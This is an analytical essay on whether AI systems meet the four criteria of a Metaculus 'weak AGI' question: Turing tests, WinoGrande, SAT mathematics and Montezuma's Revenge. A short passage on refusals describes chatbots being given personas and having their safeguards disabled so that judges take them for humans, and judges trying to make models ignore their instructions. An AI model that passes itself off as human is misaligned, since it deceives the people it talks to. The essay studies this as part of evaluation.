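Loebner judges must have been harder to fool than Jones and Bergen's. If they had been equally easy to fool, GPT-4.5 would almost certainly have won silver, but ELIZA would also have had a 23% chance. A final with four programs no better than ELIZA would have produced at least one winner about 65% of the time, or 44% using ELIZA's rate from the 15-minute experiment. The real contest never awarded the medal in nearly three decades. One reason for the difference may be that judges in 2025 expected a machine to sound like ChatGPT, so ELIZA's rudeness worked in its favour, which it wouldn't have done in 2018. Still, the 94% is best read as an upper estimate.

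The judges may also not be independent. If all four know the same trick, they will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always agree, the chance of silver is *p*, which is 73% for GPT-4.5 instead of 94%.

A perfect imitation of a human would fail to win silver in 5 contests out of 16. To win 19 out of 20, a program would need to beat the human with about three-quarters of the judges. So by "reliably" Aguirre can't have meant that a system wins nearly every time it tries, unless he wanted a machine that seems *more* human than people do. A single win doesn't establish reliability either, because a program that fools only 30% of judges would still win silver in about a third of its attempts.

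The sensible reading of "reliably" is a high enough win rate over many judges. Telling a 50% program from a 30% program with reasonable confidence takes roughly 40 verdicts, ten times as many as a program got in the 2018 finals. Jones and Bergen had plenty of verdicts, but a convincing test for the Metaculus question would also need judges and conversations more like Loebner's. At 25 minutes each, 40 rounds would take almost 17 hours of questioning for one system.

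### Refusals and too much knowledge

Some people who follow the question think that public chatbots can't pass a Turing test, however capable they are. They argue that a judge can identify a chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, which prompts a formal explanation of why it can't help, or by asking something that hardly anyone knows, which prompts a flawless answer.

The usual reply is that developers gave the models these habits and can change them. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it admits to being an AI, and that developers could use fine-tuning to get the persona's behaviour without a prompt. Two results are decent evidence for the reply. After GPT-3.5 failed the live test, Zhang and colleagues tried LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, in 188 trials with 28 judges. The judges were no longer always right,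 although they improved as conversations went on. GPT-4.5's rise from 36% to 73% came from a prompt alone.

Refusing to explain how to make a chemical weapon doesn't necessarily expose a machine, because most people couldn't explain it and would find the question strange. A chatbot gives itself away by adding a lecture, whereas a 19-year-old might refuse just as firmly by typing "why would u ask me that".

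I don't think, however, that the reply gets a system over the line by itself.

The question requires a system that has passed, or that its developers vouch can pass, not just a model that somebody could adapt. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt passed five-minute tests with lay judges, but OpenAI has since withdrawn the model. Judges who tried to make the models ignore their instructions were among the most successful, and a determined panel would try this in every round.

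### Turing's own test

A different criticism is that nobody had run the test as Turing described it. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) makes this criticism of the earlier studies, mainly because they all limited the length of the game, which Turing never did. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises Jones and Bergen's 2024 GPT-4 experiment on similar grounds. Jones and Bergen addressed one common complaint in their later experiments by adding the third party.

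Jones and Bergen reply that Turing was vague about the details and that he did suggest five minutes. Turing's article begins with a game in which a man pretends to be a woman and a judge has to tell him from a real one. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that the five minutes come from a separate prediction, that around the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. The critics therefore seem to be right about the text, because Turing compared the machine's success rate with the man's, while Jones and Bergen compared it with 50%.

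Machines have clearly fulfilled the prediction, about 25 years late. Judges were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona and 64% of the time without it. ELIZA did not meet the threshold, since judges were right about it 77% of the time. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter who raised the word-counting question accepted this argument and withdrew the claim that no AI had passed Turing's test, but still thought a stricter test would be better evidence about AGI.

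A test can depart from Turing's article and still count for the Metaculus question, because Aguirre's criterion refers to the Loebner Silver Prize, which had time limits and no game about men and women. The complaint about time applies to both standards, though, and Jones and Bergen accept that results could still differ in tests that last an hour or more or use experts in AI or psychology as judges.

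## The Winograd schema test

Aguirre's second test comes from Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, who proposed it in 2011 to replace the Turing test. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern complained in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that the Turing test rewards deception, because a machine can't answer a question like "How tall are you?" without making something up. In transcripts of the Loebner contest, they found puns, jokes and clever asides, but hardly any direct answers. They wanted questions that a program couldn't dodge and whose answers anyone could mark.

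### Why one word changes

Levesque's best-known schema is about a trophy and a suitcase, and its answer changes when "big" becomes "small". The test includes only one of the two versions, chosen at random.

A program can average better than guessing only if it uses the word that changes between the two sentences, here "big" or "small". A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun, or the noun that is more common in books, ignores that word. It therefore gives the same answer to both sentences and gets exactly one right. On a test made of one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, it will average 50%, the same as guessing.

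Levesque and his co-authors then tried to choose words for which counting wouldn't supply that clue. They called the resulting schemas "Google-proof", meaning that access to a vast amount of text wouldn't help much. In one, Joan thanks Susan for the help she had "given" or "received". The two verbs occur in similar contexts, and English text doesn't connect either verb with the name Joan rather than Susan. To work out who "she" is, a program seems to need to know that people give thanks for help they receive.

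Many pairs fail this requirement. In a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, a program needs to know only that pills can't be pregnant. In one about a racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" is going so fast, a program can choose the racecar by associating it with the word "fast", so Levesque and colleagues recommended replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. Other pairs are too ambiguous. If Frank is jealous when Bill says that "he" won, the winner is clearly Bill, but if Frank is pleased, either of them could have won.

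### The original collection and the 2016 contest

These constraints kept the collection small. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of it in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day and producing about three schemas an hour. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how promising ideas failed. In one, Tom's books are full of mistakes, and some of "them" are quite foolish or, in the other version, quite worthless. Davis had to drop it because "foolish mistake" is a common phrase. The published collection now has 150 schemas, and researchers usually report results on a standard set of 273 single sentences taken from it.

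The only contest took place on 11 July 2016 at IJCAI, an international AI conference. To win $25,000, a program had to score at least 90% in each of two rounds and come within five points of human performance. Because schemas were slow to write, the first round used 60 ambiguous pronouns, mostly from existing books and articles. One was the "it" in "and it did", which follows a donkey's wish that a wart on its leg would disappear.

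Four contestants entered six programs. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the best score was 58.33%, or 35 out of 60, by two programs from Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China. Neither program had scored above 48.33% until the organisers corrected unexpected punctuation in the input files, which the programs had mishandled. Nobody qualified for the second round, so the organisers never held it. Because only that round contained real Winograd schemas, the Winograd Schema Challenge never tested a program on one.

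The organisers offered the contest again for 2018, but Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz confirm in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that it ran only once. Its sponsor, the software company Nuance, withdrew, and Commonsense Reasoning, the group promoting the challenge, announced that the prize was no longer available. Forecasters had the same trouble as with the Loebner silver medal. On Metaculus, 77 people forecast the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge, with a median of 88.7%, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous.

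### Language models reach 90% on the original sentences

The forecasters were roughly right about the technology. In 2018, two researchers at Google, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, substituted each of the two candidates for the pronoun in a sentence and used a language model to calculate which version was more probable. Their method got 63.7% of the 273 sentences right. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7% in 2019, and in May of that year Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5% by fine-tuning a model called BERT on similar problems. In November, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported 90.1% with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT.

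That is 246 correct sentences out of 273, the fewest that reach 90%. When Aguirre wrote his question two months later, a narrow system had already reached 90% on the original collection, which is presumably why he asked for "a robust version" and gave WinoGrande as his example.

Some of the original sentences were easier than intended because obvious word associations point to the answer. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs much more than repairing trees. Other researchers found 37 such sentences, 13.6% of the set. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would average only 57%, so these associations explain little of RoBERTa's score.

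A better explanation is that Levesque's argument concerned simple statistics, such as how often two words occur together. Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and their co-authors accept that counting search results was much too crude a standard. A large language model estimates the probability of a whole sentence in context, which was enough to solve most schemas.

### How WinoGrande was built

Sakaguchi and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) suspected that RoBERTa was exploiting patterns too subtle for people to notice. They wanted a much larger collection than the original, with fewer of these patterns.

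Sakaguchi's team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 40 cents for each pair of sentences. To vary the topics, the team gave each worker a random article from the how-to site WikiHow and required the pair to include a word from it. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70% of its words with the other. The workers wrote about 77,000 sentences. Three other workers then checked each sentence, and the team kept it only if most of them chose the right answer, found the answer unambiguous and couldn't work it out from only the words next to the pronoun. About 53,000 sentences passed.

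A filtering program called AfLite then removed items that were too predictable:

1. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 5,000 of the sentences, used another 1,000 to check it, and discarded all 6,000.
2. They ran the remaining 47,000 or so through this model to turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence inside the model.
3. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a different random 10,000 embeddings, and had each predict the answers to all the sentences it hadn't trained on.
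4. They scored every sentence by the share of these predictions that were right.
5. They removed the 500 highest-scoring sentences, provided that at least 75% of the predictions for each had been right.
6. They repeated steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 500 sentences met the 75% condition, or too few sentences remained to train the classifiers.

The classifiers can only add up weighted numbers, so they can do little reasoning. If most of them get a sentence right, its embedding probably contains a simple pattern that reveals the answer. For example, the filter flagged a pair of sentences in which William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak in one sentence and very strong in the other. A program can match the unflattering word with the unflattering description without knowing anything about climbing.

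The filter left 12,282 sentences: 1,767 for the test set, 1,267 for a development set, used to check a system while it is being built, and the rest for training. The researchers also released about 31,000 of the rejected sentences as extra training material, bringing the training total to 40,938.

The filtered collection is much harder than the original. When Sakaguchi's team fine-tuned RoBERTa on an older set of student-written problems, it scored 83.1% on the 273 sentences but 58.9% on WinoGrande. When they trained it on WinoGrande but hid everything before the last few words, it scored 50.0%, so the words around the blank did not reveal the answer. Part of the difficulty may be specific to RoBERTa, though, because the team used its embeddings to choose which sentences to remove.

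People scored 94.0% by majority vote among three workers on each question, so a typical person working alone would probably do a little worse.

The filter also weakened Levesque's original safeguard, because it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and his co-authors say that about a third of the filtered sentences have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. When twins are missing, a rule that ignores the changed word can be right more than half the time.

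### The scores

Passing this test after fine-tuning on thousands of WinoGrande sentences is very different from passing it as a general-purpose model. Both kinds of system have scored above 90%, but the fine-tuned ones did so first.

Fine-tuned systems improved quickly on WinoGrande. RoBERTa scored 79.1% in 2019, and UnifiedQA scored 89.4% in 2020. In the comparison by Kocijan's team, UNICORN was the first to exceed 90%, with 91.3%. Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues built UNICORN from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They trained it on five other collections of common-sense questions, then on WinoGrande itself (*UNICORN on RAINBOW*, 2021).

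The UNICORN paper gives 86.6% instead, which is the system's score on the official WinoGrande ranking. That ranking measured accuracy after training on five amounts of data, from 160 sentences to all 40,938, and combined the results into the area under a curve. A system that needs a lot of training data does badly on this measure even if its final accuracy is high. UNICORN's accuracy after full training was 91.3%, and this is the relevant number because Aguirre's criterion doesn't mention areas or training sizes.

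GPT-3 didn't reach 90% on either collection, though it often gets credit for passing. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, gives 88.6% on the original sentences, which is 242 out of 273 and four short of the threshold. For WinoGrande, Wizwand's *Commonsense Reasoning on Winogrande v1.1 (test)* lists 70.2% with no examples in the prompt, 73.2% with one and 77.7% with several. GPT-3 also scored 80.1% on a true-or-false version of the challenge, but a system that always gives the more common answer scores 65.1% on that version.

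Later general-purpose models did better, and Google's PaLM 2 passed. Its technical report (May 2023) gives it a score of 90.9%, against 87.5% for GPT-4. HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Winogrande* lists the same score for GPT-4 and 88.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, both with five examples. It also lists a fine-tuned Google model, ST-MoE, at 96.1%, above the human score.

| Date | System | Method | Original 273 sentences | WinoGrande | Source |
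| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | fine-tuned | 90.1% | 79.1% | Sakaguchi and colleagues |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | few-shot | 88.6% | 77.7% | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*; Wizwand |
| 2020 | UnifiedQA | fine-tuned | not given | 89.4% | Kocijan and colleagues |
| 2021 | UNICORN | fine-tuned | not given | 91.3% | Kocijan and colleagues |
| 2022 | ST-MoE | fine-tuned | not given | 96.1% | HyperAI |
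| 2023 | GPT-4 | few-shot | not given | 87.5% | HyperAI |
| 2023 | PaLM 2 | general-purpose | not given | 90.9% | PaLM 2 technical report |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | few-shot | not given | 88.5% | HyperAI |
| 2019 | People | majority of three (WinoGrande) | 96.5% | 94.0% | Sakaguchi and colleagues |

A narrow system had therefore passed by 2021 at the latest, and a general-purpose one by May 2023 at the latest. PaLM 2 passed by a small margin, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus narrowly missed. If their developers used the development set, whose answers are public, PaLM 2 had about 11 more correct answers than it needed out of 1,267, and Claude 3 Opus had about 20 too few. Chance alone could move either score by more than one and a half percentage points. Models' other abilities have improved greatly since March 2024, so it would be surprising if the best models of late 2026 couldn't reach 90%, though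 this is an inference rather than a test result.

UNICORN's passing score does little to resolve the whole question, because Aguirre requires one unified system to pass all four tests. UNICORN's developers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for WinoGrande, and that copy can't hold a conversation or play Montezuma's Revenge. PaLM 2's score therefore counts for more than a specialized model's.

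### Whether the scores showed common sense

Levesque expected that a program would need common sense to solve his schemas. In their paper on the challenge's defeat, Davis, Morgenstern and their co-authors concluded that they and Levesque had been wrong about this. They still thought the schemas were easy for people to solve and easy to mark, but they no longer thought the challenge was an adequate test of common sense.

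In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had written to warn Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without any understanding. The computer scientist Ed Hovy had told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Kocijan, the paper's first author, was a graduate student when he built one of the first systems to do much better than chance.

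The strongest evidence comes from a study by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, which Kocijan's team discuss at length. Elazar's group attributed the apparent progress to lenient scoring, leftover patterns in the sentences, and knowledge that leaked in from large training sets. When they corrected for these in the tests and training, existing models scored significantly lower.

In 2013 the AI researcher Charles Ortiz suggested that programs should have to explain their choices, but the challenge's creators saw no clear way to mark the explanations. Other researchers later built collections of correct and incorrect explanations. At the time of the 2022 paper, models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation. Aguirre's requirement that the system be able to discuss its answers to Winograd schemas is close to Ortiz's proposal, though Aguirre intended it to check that the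 system is unified.

Training on WinoGrande did, however, help RoBERTa on a quite different test, about causes and effects. Its score on that test rose from 86.4% to 90.6% when Sakaguchi's team trained it on WinoGrande first. The team warned that both tests might contain similar accidental patterns, in which case the improvement would be little evidence of common sense.

The criticism also applies less to general-purpose models. Elazar's experiments tested systems trained specifically for the task, as Kocijan and his co-authors acknowledge. A fine-tuned model might apply the fact that small things fit into big ones only when choosing a noun. A model that scores 88% after a handful of examples has had far less opportunity to learn the quirks of the test, so its score is arguably better evidence of common sense than UNICORN's 91.3%.

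Kocijan's team also wrote that language models often gave nonsensical answers. This described the models of the time and may not hold for those of 2026. Their main point, which doesn't depend on the year, is that choosing between two nouns in a short sentence covers a small part of common sense, and that the original schemas hardly touch subjects such as ethics or what one person believes about another's beliefs. This matters less for the Metaculus question than for AI research, since Aguirre's criterion requires only a score.

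### Flawed sentences and contamination

Kocijan and his co-authors found sentences in WinoGrande's filtered set that break Levesque's rules. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the system must identify who had terrible nerves, which takes only word association. In another, square tablecloths don't cover round tables, and the system must identify which of the two were square. A third, about choosing a knife over a gun for a duel, is hard for anyone to follow.

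Easy sentences raise scores, but confusing sentences and wrong answers in the key lower them. A majority of three people disagreed with the key on 6% of the questions, either because they were wrong or because the key was. If most of those were errors in the key, a system with perfect common sense would score about 94%, only four points above the minimum for passing Aguirre's test.

ST-MoE may have reached 96.1% despite this because a fine-tuned system can learn the habits of the people who wrote the questions, including their consistent mistakes. A model given five examples can't learn much about those habits. This could explain part of the gap between fine-tuned and general-purpose models, so GPT-4's 87.5% doesn't necessarily mean that it failed at common sense on one question in eight.

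Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores. It was a serious concern for the original collection, which had been on the web for years. The GPT-3 paper flagged 45% of the original sentences as possibly present in the training data. On the others, GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of its result. Still, GPT-3 was probably further from 90% than its four-sentence shortfall suggests.

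The known contamination of WinoGrande is small. *WinoWhat* (2025), a collection of paraphrased WinoGrande sentences, cites an estimate that 1.1% of the development set appeared online between December 2020 and October 2023. That is about 14 questions, so a model could gain at most 1.1 points by memorising them all. OpenAI found a similar share, 0.9%, in a sample of 1,000 questions for GPT-4. Neither estimate covers text from after 2023, which the newest models have trained on. *WinoWhat* also cites work on other tests showing that researchers had underestimated the effect of even slight contamination.

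Paraphrasing is a sensible response because it keeps a sentence's meaning but changes the wording that a model might have memorised. It can't fix wrong answers in the key, which someone has to find and correct by going through the questions.

### Missing scores for current models

Developers of the leading models seem to have mostly stopped publishing WinoGrande scores. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Winogrande* leaderboard still ranked GPT-4, a model from 2023, first among 21 models. The list is incomplete, since PaLM 2 and Claude 3 Opus both scored higher than GPT-4, and it could be missing newer results too. But a three-year-old model would be unlikely to lead if companies routinely reported WinoGrande scores for their best models.

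An obvious reason to stop using the test is that it can't distinguish much between better models. People score 94% on it and a model from 2023 scored 90.9%, and errors in the answer key may account for part of the remaining gap.

Researchers can also no longer score new systems on the official test set. Its answers were never public, and according to the data set's instructions, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *WinoGrande*, researchers could get a test score only by submitting predictions to Ai2's online ranking. Ai2 announced that it would archive its rankings in mid-May 2025 and accept no more submissions. Researchers now have to use the development set, whose answers anyone can download.

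This obstacle is much smaller than the lack of a Loebner-style Turing test. The development set has only 1,267 two-choice questions, so a developer, a member of Aguirre's panel or an interested forecaster could test a current model on them in an afternoon. The model would need 1,141 correct answers to pass. A company could also vouch for the result without publishing it.

A sceptical panel might prefer sentences that no model has been trained on. Aguirre's wording allows a comparable data set, and in 2015 Davis wrote 60 schemas that he had not published when the paper on the challenge's defeat appeared. But 60 questions are too few to settle a close case. A model whose true accuracy was 85% would have more than a one-in-six chance of getting the 54 correct answers it needed.

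## The SAT mathematics test

Aguirre's third criterion requires a score at the 75th percentile of students, which was 600 out of 800 in 2016. This doesn't mean getting 75% of the questions right, though people sometimes describe it that way. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), reporting a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, credited GPT-4 with "75% SAT performance".

### Correct answers, scores and percentiles

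The College Board, which runs the SAT, turns a student's answers into a percentile in three steps, described in its *Understanding SAT Scores* (2017). It first counts the correct answers, with no deduction for wrong ones. It then converts the count into a scaled score between 200 and 800, using a table that allows for small differences in difficulty between versions of the exam. Finally, it compares the scaled score with other students' scores. A student at the 75th percentile has done at least as well as 75% of them.

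The table changes slightly from one test date to the next. *How Do You Calculate Digital SAT Score?*, by the test-preparation company PrepScholar, gives an example in which the same number of correct answers earns 800 on one date and 790 on another.

The mathematics section had 58 questions after the College Board redesigned the exam in 2016. If every question were worth the same number of points, the conversion would be:

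scaled score ≈ 200 + 600 × (correct answers ÷ 58)

By this formula, a score of 600 takes about 39 correct answers, or two-thirds of the exam. The true number may be one or two higher, because the real tables aren't quite linear. For 51 correct answers, the formula gives 728, but the table OpenAI used for GPT-4 seems to have given 710. Getting 75% of the questions right would give a score of roughly 650, so the misreading makes the test sound harder than it is.

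It may persist because 600 happens to be 75% of 800. But dividing an SAT score by 800 doesn't give a meaningful percentage, since a student who gets every question wrong still receives 200 points. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) compares GPT-4o's share of correct answers, 87.04%, with a figure of 87.50% for GPT-4, and concludes that GPT-4o did slightly worse. The 87.50% is actually GPT-4's scaled score of 700 divided by 800. GPT-4 answered 87.9% of its questions correctly, so GPT-4o's share was still slightly lower, but the difference is less than one question, which is too small to be meaningful.

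Percentiles also depend on the comparison group. The College Board publishes one set for all American students in grades 11 and 12, estimated from a weighted sample, and another for those who took the SAT, who do better on average. In 2017 a mathematics score of 520 was at the 57th percentile of all students but the 45th of test-takers. Aguirre wrote only "the corresponding year's human students", but his figure of 600 suggests that he meant test-takers, the stricter comparison. A total of 1200 on the exam's two sections, or 600 on each, was at the 76th percentile of test-takers in 2017 and the 81st of all students.

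The score at the 75th percentile also changes slightly over the years. Using figures from 2022, OpenAI put a mathematics score of 590 at about the 70th percentile. PrepScholar's *SAT Percentiles and Score Rankings*, using more recent figures, puts 580 at the 73rd. These differences could affect whether a score near 600 reaches the 75th percentile, but not whether a score near 700 does.

Aguirre's "circa 2015-2020" also covers two versions of the exam, because the SAT was redesigned in that period. According to *GPT takes the SAT* (Suresh and Rawat, 2024), the old version had 54 mathematics questions, allowed calculators throughout and penalised wrong answers. The new version banned calculators in one part, added trigonometry and complex numbers, and put more weight on data analysis and word problems and less on geometry. A system could presumably qualify on either version.

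### Geometry programs of the 2010s

Before language models could do mathematics, researchers wrote separate programs for separate kinds of question. *A Survey of Question Answering for Math and Science Problem* (2017) describes two of them from 2015. ALGES turned algebra word problems into equations, and GeoS, by Minjoon Seo and colleagues, answered SAT geometry questions from their text and diagrams. GeoS worked as follows:

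1. It found the points, lines and circles in the diagram and matched them with the words that referred to them.
2. It translated the text and the diagram into logical statements, for example that a certain line crosses a certain circle, and gave each statement a confidence score.
3. It handed the statements to a solver, which looked for positions of the points that satisfied them and worked out the answer.

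GeoS scored 49% on SAT geometry questions. One problem in the survey shows why it needed the diagram. Line AB crosses a circle at D, line AC crosses it at E, and the lengths given are AE = 4, AC = 24 and AB = 16. By a standard theorem, AD × AB = AE × AC, so AD is 6. But the theorem applies only if B and C are also on the circle, which the problem's text doesn't state.

GeoS could not solve some SAT-style questions because its set of geometric constraints was incomplete, according to *Discourse in Multimedia* (2018). The 2018 project kept GeoS's method of reading the text and diagram but added axioms of geometry written as rules, so that the program could reason from one fact to the next as a student would. Researchers also collected more problems. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) lists 186 in the original GeoS collection, 1,406 in a successor that imitated the SAT, and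 3,002 in the later Geometry3K.

None of these programs was close to passing Aguirre's test. Most of the redesigned section is algebra and data analysis, so even a perfect geometry solver would have failed it. Specialist geometry programs did eventually improve, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2 solves olympiad geometry problems at the level of a gold medallist. But *Pi-GPS* (2025) criticizes such efforts for concentrating on language and neglecting the diagram. It proposes using the diagram to resolve ambiguities in the text, much as in the problem about the circle.

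### GPT-4's result

The first well-documented score above 600 came from a general-purpose model, GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gives it a score of 700 on SAT mathematics, at about the 89th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 590, ten points below the 2016 threshold. The College Board puts a margin of 30 points either side of any section score, so GPT-3.5 might have passed on another version of the exam. GPT-4's score exceeded the threshold by more than that margin.

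OpenAI used one exam to refine how it prompted the model, then ran another of the same type once for the final score. The prompt began with questions from a similar exam, with answers and worked explanations. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each new question before choosing a letter. OpenAI converted the number of correct answers into a scaled score using the chart from an official sample SAT on PrepScholar's site.

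OpenAI's breakdown lists all 58 questions as multiple choice. A real SAT also has questions without answer options, which OpenAI's description of its method doesn't mention. If OpenAI added options to those questions, it made them somewhat easier, but probably not by enough to raise a score from below 600 to 700.

GPT-4 received the questions as text, with any diagrams or graphs inserted as images. OpenAI also tested a version without vision, which received only a label and a meaningless file name in place of each image. This version could lose marks because it lacked information that a student would have, but it lost very few.

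| Version of GPT-4 | All 58 questions | Without the contaminated questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With images | 710 (about 91st percentile) | 700 (about 89th) |
| Without images | 700 (about 89th) | 690 (about 89th) |

The right-hand column comes from OpenAI's contamination check. OpenAI stripped the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random stretches of 50 characters, and searched the training data for them. It found a match for 4 of the 58 questions. GPT-4 got all four right, along with 47 of the other 54. OpenAI reported the lower of the two scores for each exam, which is why the usual figure is 700 rather than 710.

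The check can miss a question if the copy in the training data differs slightly in wording. But if about 40 correct answers are enough for a score of 600, GPT-4 could have lost 11 of its 51 and still passed. Undetected contamination would change that result only if it were nearly three times as common as the contamination OpenAI found, and if GPT-4 would have got every affected question wrong without having seen it in training.

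OpenAI did no training specifically for the exams it gave GPT-4, and the extra training that turned the model into a chatbot doesn't seem to have helped with the SAT mathematics test. GPT-4 got 91% of the questions right before that training and 86% after it. Its ability apparently came from learning to predict text, including some published collections of mathematics problems that OpenAI had deliberately mixed in.

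### Using just the exam pages

GPT-4 easily met the required score, but OpenAI's test didn't follow the rule that the system should work from "just images of the exam pages". Someone had already separated the questions, turned them into text and put the diagrams in the right places. A system given only the page images has to do all of this itself. It must also read printed fractions and exponents correctly, since mistaking an exponent for an ordinary number can make it get an easy problem wrong.

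OpenAI's report contains evidence that GPT-4 could read pages from images. In one example, GPT-4 worked from an image of a French physics exam question with a diagram and derived the temperature along a metal bar. In another, it summarised a research paper from images of three of its pages. OpenAI chose which examples to publish, so they don't show how often GPT-4 misread a page.

There seems to be no published test in which a model took a complete SAT mathematics section from 2015 to 2020 from page images alone. Suresh and Rawat gave GPT-4 exams from 2008 to 2023, but they typed out the questions and left out any with graphics or large tables, because good models that accepted images weren't yet available to them. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* reports that in 2024 GPT-4o correctly answered 47 of 54 mathematics questions on a practice test for the newer digital SAT, which is outside Aguirre's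 range of years.

This gap in the evidence matters less because GPT-4 scored at least 690 without seeing any diagrams. A system that reads the words and formulas can therefore pass comfortably even if it misunderstands every diagram. A late-2026 model that can read printed mathematics should have no trouble with this criterion. A strict panel could still ask for a demonstration, which would be easy to give because the College Board has published practice exams from the right years with their answers and conversion tables. *Scoring SAT Practice Test 1* shows students how to calculate their scores.

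### The limit of fewer than ten exams

Aguirre's original limit on training data applied only to SAT exams. Systems could train on other mathematics problems that were "arguably distinct from SAT exams". Our World in Data's March 2023 copy of the question includes this condition, but copies from February and March 2026 don't. Metaculus doesn't appear to have explained who removed it, when, or why.

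The condition made sense for the systems people had in mind in January 2020. Nine exams in the 2016 format contain 522 mathematics questions, which is enough to show a program what the test looks like but not enough to drill it on every type of question. A developer training a program specifically for the SAT would choose the practice material and could easily count the exams in it.

Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of web text that nobody selects page by page, and the web contains a lot of SAT material. Suresh and Rawat found exams covering 2008 to 2023 on test-preparation sites. A general web crawl would probably pick up more than nine of them.

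Outsiders can't check this because developers of the leading models keep their training data secret. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives no details of how the company assembled the data, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index's *OpenAI* (2024) gave OpenAI a score of zero on disclosing even the amount of data.

OpenAI itself would have had trouble counting the SAT exams in its training data. Its contamination check takes a known exam and searches the data for it. Counting every SAT exam would require a list of all the exams ever published and a decision about what counts as one. A website might reproduce half an exam, or a student might post a single question to a forum. If the training data contain one question from each of 58 exams, it isn't obvious whether that counts as one exam or 58. The four matches that OpenAI found show that some questions from one exam were in the data, but not how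 many other exams were there.

Developers could have avoided the problem by removing SAT material before training, but had no reason to. One commenter on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, on the betting site Manifold, guessed that every current language model had seen SAT questions and that nobody would bother to exclude them for Metaculus. Another added that developers might want such questions because they could improve a model's mathematics.

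There was still a good reason for the limit. A high score means less if a model has seen hundreds of similar questions, even when it has never seen the ones on the test. Suresh and Rawat found that GPT-4 did better on recent exams than on old ones, and concluded that the exam had become easier by 71 points between 2008 and 2023. GPT-4 could also have done better on recent exams because its training data included more of them. But students prepare with past papers too, so some familiarity with the format seems fair when comparing a model with them.

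Removing the condition fits poorly with Metaculus's reluctance to change open questions, because it made one of the criteria easier after well over a thousand people had made forecasts. But if applied literally, the condition could have disqualified every leading language model, or left the panel to rule on something it had no way to check. Most forecasters don't seem to have taken it literally. In March 2023, when it was still in force, their median date was only about two years away, which would be a strange forecast if they expected a developer to filter the SAT out of its training data first.

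Without the limit, the earliest plausible date for passing the SAT criterion is 14 March 2023, when OpenAI announced GPT-4 and published its score. That date requires the panel to accept GPT-4's reading of other printed pages as enough evidence that it could have read an SAT. If the panel requires a test from page images, the date is when the first such test took place, or when a developer credibly stated that its model could pass one. With the limit, GPT-4 would also have needed an assurance about its training data that OpenAI never gave. Removing the limit means that later systems don't need that assurance either, but it doesn't make the whole question resolve to 2023, because one system has to meet all four criteria.

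### Metaculus question 512

In a separate question, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT* (question 512), Metaculus asked whether this would happen by 2025. The question closed with 394 forecasters and a community prediction of 70%, and the middle half of the forecasts fell between 62% and 80%. Metaculus had still not resolved it in late December 2024, 21 months after OpenAI published GPT-4's score of 700.

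The deadline in the title was still a few days away, so the delay doesn't show that Metaculus had rejected GPT-4's result. But Metaculus can settle a question early once the event has clearly happened, and it had not done so here.

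## Montezuma's Revenge and the game-playing programs

Aguirre's fourth test uses the Atari 2600 version of Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game that Parker Brothers published in 1984. The player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through an Aztec pyramid full of rolling skulls, laser gates and disappearing floors. The game is short if you know the way. Lobsterzelda (2019) finished all three levels in three minutes in *Submission #6398* by planning every button press in an emulator, which is software that imitates the console. The 100 hours of play in Aguirre's test is enough to repeat that run about 2,000 times.

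A program that learns by trial and error doesn't know the way, and the score gives it very little help.

### The first key

The game starts in a room with two locked doors. To open one, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, climb down another ladder, get past a skull and climb up to a key, then go all the way back. A bad fall is fatal. Lintunen and Machado (2026) estimate in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that a program needs about 70 decisions to reach the key, and only the last of these earns any points.

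After taking the key, a player can get back to the doors faster by dying, because they keep the key and restart where they entered the room. *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (2017) points out that it therefore makes sense to die on purpose. Lobsterzelda's run includes five deliberate deaths.

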